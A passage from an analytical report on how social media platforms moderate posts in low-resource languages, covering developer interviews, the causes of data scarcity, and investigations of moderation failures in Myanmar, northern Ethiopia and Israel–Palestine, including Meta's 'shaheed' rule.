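These habits can damage the data from which models learn. A platform that trains on its own decisions may record disguised abuse as harmless because nobody caught it, and may do the same with Quechua posts that nobody could read. If the platform instead learns to treat odd spelling as suspicious, it may flag people who aren't disguising anything, such as the many Tamil speakers who use Latin letters because Tamil keyboards are hard to find. A researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that models learn to recognize disguises through regular retraining, so users have to keep inventing new ones. Each new spelling divides an already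 small amount of text among more forms of the same word.

Mass reporting, in which many people report the same post or account until the platform removes it, could corrupt the labels more directly. The tactic was common in the Maghreb and also appeared in East Africa. A Tanzanian creator asked friends to report an account that was using her name and photographs, which seems fair, but a hostile group can do the same to a journalist. If a hurried moderator removes the journalist's harmless posts and that decision becomes training data, the model learns to label their words as abusive.

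Elswah and colleagues confirm that moderators' decisions are used as training data, but none of the studies traces the effect of a reporting campaign on a model, so that effect is an inference. Platforms could reduce the risk by keeping posts reported in coordinated campaigns out of the training set until a second person has checked them. JamiiForums has a similar weakness because it automatically hides posts that users have reported several times, before a moderator reviews them.

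Users who know someone at Meta can also contact them directly. A second Tanzanian creator reported a fake Facebook account in Swahili for about a month without success, then emailed someone she knew at the company, and the account was gone in under two hours. She had assumed that Swahili was the obstacle, but evidently Meta could deal with the case once an employee looked at it.

### What developers say

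Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 people who build language tools or systems that detect harmful content. Six worked on Tamil, six on Swahili, five on Maghrebi Arabic, three on Quechua and two on Indian languages more generally. Twelve had academic affiliations, and four worked on safety at large technology companies. The study covers the same four languages as the Center's project and has one researcher in common with it, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent studies.

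Academic developers complained most about access to posts. One Swahili researcher wanted to study how hate speech had changed between Kenyan elections. In 2007–08 people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), and by 2022 they were borrowing phrases from a popular song. The researcher could not get posts from either period. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and TikTok limited its research access to the United States and Europe. Researchers who collected posts with their own software found that it often mislabelled romanised text as English.

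The next complaint was about money. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team put the United States first. Small firms said big companies wanted their datasets only for free, and a Quechua linguist reported that Google had proposed unpaid work. In Kenya and Tanzania, Swahili developers couldn't buy the chips they needed and relied on contacts in America.

Developers also blamed text-processing steps designed for English. Stemming, for example, cuts words to their roots, so a program treats "beautiful" and "beautify" alike. Tamil builds long words by adding endings to a root, which makes mistakes more likely. One developer described software that reduced a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment to *mulai* ("sprout"), and the model then ignored it. Normalisation, which turns "baaaad" into "bad", can confuse a drawn-out *ama* ("yes") with a distorted *amma* ("mother")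 in a gendered slur.

These examples are convincing, but mostly older classifiers use stemming. XLM-R and chatbots don't need it, so a platform could avoid such errors by changing its software. The developers' criticism of tokenisers applies to newer models too. The interviews don't show how often any of these faults leads to a wrong decision.

### Why the data are scarce

Shahid and colleagues argue that people and institutions caused the shortage of data in these languages. In their account, colonial governments suppressed local languages, which reduced the amount of text available to digitise later. Early computers then supported non-Latin scripts badly, which pushed people into romanised and mixed writing that today's tools handle poorly. Speakers now produce huge amounts of text on social media, but the platforms don't share it and have little financial reason to pay for labels. The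 industry also prefers methods that need enormous datasets, so the shortage does more harm than it would with methods built on knowledge of grammar.

The commercial part of this argument is stronger. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its budget for fighting misinformation on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Tamil activists and researchers have offered platforms lists of slurs, including a free list of over 600 entries covering Indian languages. Word lists are crude and can cause wrongful removals, but the platforms' failure to use free expert help is hard to explain by a shortage of data.

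The colonial part is plausible but explains less. Japan suppressed Korean while it ruled Korea, yet Korean is now in the second-best class in the ranking by Joshi and colleagues. Later wealth and government support can evidently make up for much of the damage. Some of the damage to Tamil came after independence, when Sri Lanka made Sinhala its only national language.

Shahid and colleagues give too little credit to the view that the problem is mainly technical and that better models will close most of the gap. In the Southeast Asian tests, o3's biggest improvement over a small Llama model was in Tamil, and this didn't require any platform to change its priorities. The developers mostly described models such as XLM-R, which are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Still, a better model won't help Tamil speakers if platforms don't use it for Tamil, and it won't lead contractors to hire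 Tanzanians.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could run a current frontier model, without local training, on randomly chosen posts in Quechua and code-mixed Tamil that native speakers have labelled. If its error rates were close to those in English, the technical view would be largely right about what models can do. Researchers could also compare languages with similar amounts of text but different advertising revenue. If platforms moderated the profitable ones much better, a shortage of text couldn't be the whole explanation. Platforms could also give researchers access to data in some languages before others, which would show how much the restrictions matter.

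A policy lead told Bhatia and Elswah that, after the 2019 Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka, one American company deployed what seemed to be a hate speech classifier for Tamil and Sinhala, although outsiders had believed it had none. The policy lead couldn't say whether the company had lacked the resources until then or had chosen not to use them. The most direct test would be to compare the tools a company has with the tools it uses, in this case by checking its records for when the classifier was ready and when it was switched on.

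## Investigations of violence and wrongful removal

Interviews show how companies organise moderation, but they can't establish what happens when it fails during a war or a massacre. Investigators have examined such failures in Myanmar, northern Ethiopia, and Israel and Palestine. Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, was the main company involved in all three places. Poor handling of local languages may have contributed to the harm, but so may the company's rules, its staffing and the ranking system that decides which posts people see.

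### Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's military attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in what it called clearance operations. Most of the country's internet users used the internet mainly through Facebook. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), less than 1% of the population had a smartphone or home internet in 2009. By 2018 the country had about 20 million internet users and as many Facebook users, and most phones came with Facebook already installed.

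BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, did the assessment at Facebook's request and expense but kept control of the text. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. They did not audit the company's records, and their remit did not include judging how well Facebook carried out its policies. The report is therefore better evidence of what people in Myanmar experienced than of how many hateful posts Facebook missed.

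In August 2018, a year after the attacks on the Rohingya, Facebook had no staff in Myanmar and employed 60 people elsewhere to review Burmese posts, or three per million users. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), the company's reply to BSR, puts the number at 99 by November. That is about five per million, roughly the ratio Meta had for Danish in 2025. Denmark faces no comparable danger, so staffing that is adequate for Danish could be far too low for Burmese.

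Facebook's software at first detected little of the hate speech that the company removed in Myanmar. At the end of 2017, Facebook found only 13% of it before users reported it. That share rose to 52% by mid-2018 and 63% in the third quarter, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items. These figures cover only what Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much it missed. The third-quarter share would still have been 63% if Facebook had missed another 200,000 hateful posts.

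Burmese also had an unusual encoding problem. Computers store each character as a number, and nearly every country uses the numbers set by the Unicode standard. Most people in Myanmar used a different system, Zawgyi, so software could receive the same Burmese sentence as two different strings of numbers. A classifier trained on one version might fail on the other. Warofka writes that this made both automatic detection and user reporting harder. In response, Facebook worked on converters and stopped offering Zawgyi to new users. Unlike a shortage of training text, this problem has a fairly straightforward engineering solution.

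Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012, and one interviewee felt that Facebook had "outsourced the job to us". In July 2018 Facebook changed one rule and began removing false rumours likely to contribute to violence. Before then, it had generally made false rumours less prominent without deleting them.

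The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) documents serious abuses in Rakhine, Kachin and Shan States. The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, significantly increased tension and helped create a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had made a stronger claim that March, when he spoke of social media's "determining role", according to Time.

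Much of the hate speech was organised. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyses posts from the second half of 2017 on 43 Facebook pages. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that the investigators concluded the military had secretly built a network of pages that could reach millions of people. Better Burmese classifiers would have helped against individual posts, but finding the network partly meant tracing who ran the pages, which depends less on language.

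In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts and banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of Myanmar's armed forces. Warofka accepted that the company "weren't doing enough" before 2018. Newspapers treated this as a confession of guilt, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argues that BSR's report describes the situation differently.

BSR applied the UN's principles for business, under which a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or merely be linked to it through its products. BSR found that Facebook was linked to the incitement, because users wrote the posts, but that it contributed to violations of free expression when it removed posts by mistake. The first finding is open to question, because Facebook chose how to rank those posts. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) argues that deleting accounts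 is not enough if the company's own algorithms promote hateful content.

### Northern Ethiopia

The war in northern Ethiopia lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. Amnesty International's *Amnesty exposes Meta's alleged role in facilitating human rights abuses* (2023) introduces a longer report, *A Death Sentence for My Father*, which concludes that Meta contributed to serious abuses against the Tigrayan community. This goes further than BSR's finding on incitement in Myanmar. Amnesty was also more independent than BSR because Meta had not commissioned its report, but it presumably had less access to internal data.

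According to the Addis Standard, an Ethiopian news outlet, Amnesty blames Meta's algorithms and business practices in its report and criticizes the company for doing too little about dangerous posts despite repeated warnings from Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts. These are mostly failures of design and priorities, and Meta could have acted on a warning about a particular post without a classifier.

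Language probably made matters worse. In the AfriHate tests, GPT-4o scored lowest in Tigrinya of all 15 languages when it received no examples, and Meta's tools during the war were probably weaker than GPT-4o. But the language of the people being incited may matter more than the language of the victims. To turn other Ethiopians against Tigrayans, somebody has to write in a language those Ethiopians read, such as Amharic. Similarly, the Rohingya have their own language, but the campaign against them had to reach people who read Burmese. A low miss rate in Tigrinya would therefore be poor evidence that a platform protects Tigrayans.

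### Israel and Palestine, May 2021

The third investigation compared two languages in the same conflict. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into riots, rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. The Oversight Board later recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta commissioned BSR again.

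BSR had better access this time. Between September 2021 and April 2022, it studied internal enforcement data, examined individual removals, and interviewed staff and affected people. Its 2022 report finds both kinds of error in both languages, but in different proportions.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes, but probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic | None |
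| Reviewers | Too few for the surge, and perhaps unfamiliar with the dialect | Too few, after departures in the preceding weeks |
| Effect of the rules on terrorism | Heavy, partly because Hamas governs Gaza | Lighter |
| More common error, compared with the other language | Wrongful removal | Missed abuse |

Moderation removed more harmless posts in Arabic, which had a classifier, and left up more abuse in Hebrew, which had none. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifier had learned from the decisions of reviewers who misread Palestinian Arabic, much as classifiers in the United States learned to misclassify African American English. Hebrew reviewers mostly knew the language and its context, but there weren't enough of them.

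BSR measured wrongful removals per user, not the false positive rate. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts about armed groups in both languages. If Arabic speakers each write ten such posts in a month and Hebrew speakers write two, Arabic speakers lose five times as many posts per person, even though the error rate is the same. BSR also had no data on how much content broke the rules in each country. Its finding shows that Arabic speakers had more posts wrongly removed per person, but not how much less accurate the Arabic moderation was.

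Some of the worst mistakes did not involve a language model. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. This hid the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss police action at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta also deliberately reduced the reach of all repeatedly reshared posts in the area, and a global fault had stopped some Instagram users from resharing posts in their stories.

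The number of cases rose to up to ten times the usual level on peak days. When Meta wrongly removed a post, the author also received a "strike", and strikes could make an account harder to find or push its posts down other people's feeds. A successful appeal cancelled the strike, but people who didn't appeal kept theirs.

BSR found no intentional bias, but it found several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking rules or processes affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the report but disputed that the bias was unintentional, accusing Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians. BSR's evidence can't fully settle this, since few employees would admit to such a motive in an interview. But a missing Hebrew classifier, staff departures and a careless blocklist are enough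 to explain much of what happened.

Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* emphasised the good practice BSR had found, such as quickly creating a crisis centre with Arabic and Hebrew speakers. In its final update, Meta (2025) says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. That count is generous, since BSR had asked for more staff and resources for urgent reports from outside organisations, and Meta counts this as done because it clarified the system's scope and improved its tools.

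The most relevant change came in November 2024, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects fewer errors but gives no measurements. It dropped plans to explain removals more precisely and to track which groups hateful posts target. It therefore still has no direct measure of whether antisemitic or anti-Palestinian posts become more common in a crisis.

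### A rule about one word

The Arabic word *shaheed* is often translated as "martyr", but it can also describe someone who dies in an accident, an airstrike or a terrorist attack, and in some places it is a personal name. Urdu and many other languages have borrowed it. Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, and for years it removed any post that called a listed person "shaheed", without its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation.

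In 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep the rule. The Board put 41 written questions to the company, received 101 public comments and commissioned its own research. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, the Board found the rule far too broad. Meta had told the Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Under the rule, Meta would remove a complaint about potholes if the road was named after a listed person and the name included "shaheed". It would also remove a human rights defender's post condemning a listed person's execution without trial.

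The Board's researchers looked at more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and found only two that supported Hamas. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and nearly all of those described Palestinian casualties without mentioning anyone on the list. Meta provided more convincing evidence when it acknowledged that it might be removing "significant amounts" of speech that wasn't meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers.

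Many of these removals were correct under Meta's own rules. A classifier that applied the rules perfectly would have deleted the complaint about potholes, and an audit that used them to define harmful posts would have counted the deletion as correct. Measured precision in Arabic could therefore have been excellent while the platform removed a great deal of harmless speech. Comparisons of error rates between languages cannot measure this problem if the rule itself affects one language more.

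A minority of Board members would have kept the ban or loosened it less. They pointed out that terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, and that nobody had good data on the harm it caused or the number of harmless posts removed. CyberWell's *Shaheed* also objects to a looser rule. The majority replied that no research had shown the word leads to violence, and that Meta would still remove glorification, threats and support for terrorist groups. The majority has the better argument, since a rule that removes so much harmless speech needs some evidence that it prevents harm.

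In July 2024 Meta agreed to change the rule, four years after starting an internal review of it. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) says the company will remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list.

After the change, the number of daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), which cites the Board's analysis. The rise is consistent with the ban having suppressed a lot of speech. But news events could also have increased use of the word, and the figure excludes posts by ordinary users that only a few hundred people see.

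The Board had also asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for this policy in a form comparable across languages or regions. Meta declined, citing unspecified limitations. The EU's reporting duty doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't cover Arabic.

### Incidents since 2025

All these cases began before platforms relied on large language models for moderation. A current model could probably tell a complaint about a road from praise of a terrorist if the rule in its prompt allowed the distinction. If the prompt contained Meta's old rule, a model that followed instructions more closely would just delete harmless posts more consistently.

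The clearest recent evidence again comes from Myanmar. In *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, Human Rights Myanmar reports that it monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict. Of these, 232 were on Facebook, and the Rohingya were still among the targets. Half the Facebook posts disappeared during the monitoring. The group says it reported the rest and appealed, but most stayed up.

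Leaving a post up after a report and an appeal is harder to excuse than failing to find it. But the group judged posts by international standards, and Facebook had announced a year earlier that it was reducing some moderation. Some of the posts may have been allowed under Facebook's current rules. The group didn't run the same test in English, so its results can't show whether Burmese speakers get worse treatment than English speakers. They also don't show whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made each decision.

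It is hard to find well-documented cases in which a large language model missed incitement before an attack or wrongly removed many posts in one language. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because earlier moderation failures were also hard to document. UN investigators published their analysis of the 43 Myanmar pages more than six years after the posts appeared, and BSR could examine wrongful removals in Arabic only because Meta gave it internal data.

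### How much harm comes from unequal moderation

Wrongful removal is easier to attribute to a platform than violence is, because the platform itself deletes the post. With violence, somebody writes a post, the platform fails to remove it, the ranking system shows it to people, and some of them may then act on it. BSR wrote in 2018 that the relationship between Facebook posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". In Myanmar, the attackers included the army, which had its own plans and weapons and might well have acted without Facebook.

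Even if one counts only views of inciting posts, there may be no single correct way to divide the blame. Suppose people publish 1,000 inciting posts in a badly served language. The platform misses 60% of them, compared with 20% in English. Each post it misses gets 10,000 views if the ranking system favours angry content, and 2,000 if it doesn't. These invented figures give the following totals:

| | 60% missed | 20% missed |
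|---|---|---|
| Ranking favours angry posts | 6.0 million views | 2.0 million |
| Ranking doesn't favour them | 1.2 million | 0.4 million |

Moderation as good as that in English would cut views by 67%, and changing the ranking would cut them by 80%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because each remedy would prevent many of the same views. An investigator could therefore truthfully attribute most of the exposure to either language inequality or ranking.

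Good language coverage doesn't remove the danger of violence. Opinio Juris cites research on anti-refugee violence in Germany suggesting that Facebook made ordinary people more prone to attack foreigners, even though German has plenty of training text. The comparison of Arabic and Hebrew comes closest to isolating the effect of language tools because it covers the same company, conflict and weeks. But the two languages also differed in staffing and in how much the terrorism rules affected their speakers.

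Poor moderation in Burmese probably left more incitement online and so increased the risk of violence. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many attacks better moderation would have prevented. A platform can justify hiring more reviewers without such an estimate, because even a small chance of preventing a massacre is very valuable.

The harms also differ in how far anyone can repair them. A platform can restore a deleted post and cancel a strike against an account, although a journalist's report restored two weeks after an airstrike has lost most of its value. Damage to public debate is harder to undo, and injuries and deaths are irreversible. Both kinds of error damage public debate. The block on #AlAqsa hid a public discussion when it mattered, and in Myanmar activists and members of minorities censored themselves because of abuse that Facebook had left up.

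In May 2021, Meta wrongly removed Palestinians' posts in Arabic and missed a larger share of the abuse in Hebrew than in Arabic. Some of the Hebrew abuse it missed threatened Palestinians. Israelis also lost harmless posts and faced incitement that Meta had missed, though wrongful removals were less common in Hebrew. A table of error rates by language would not show that many of the wrongful removals in Arabic and missed threats in Hebrew affected the same Palestinians, because it would list the two errors under different languages.
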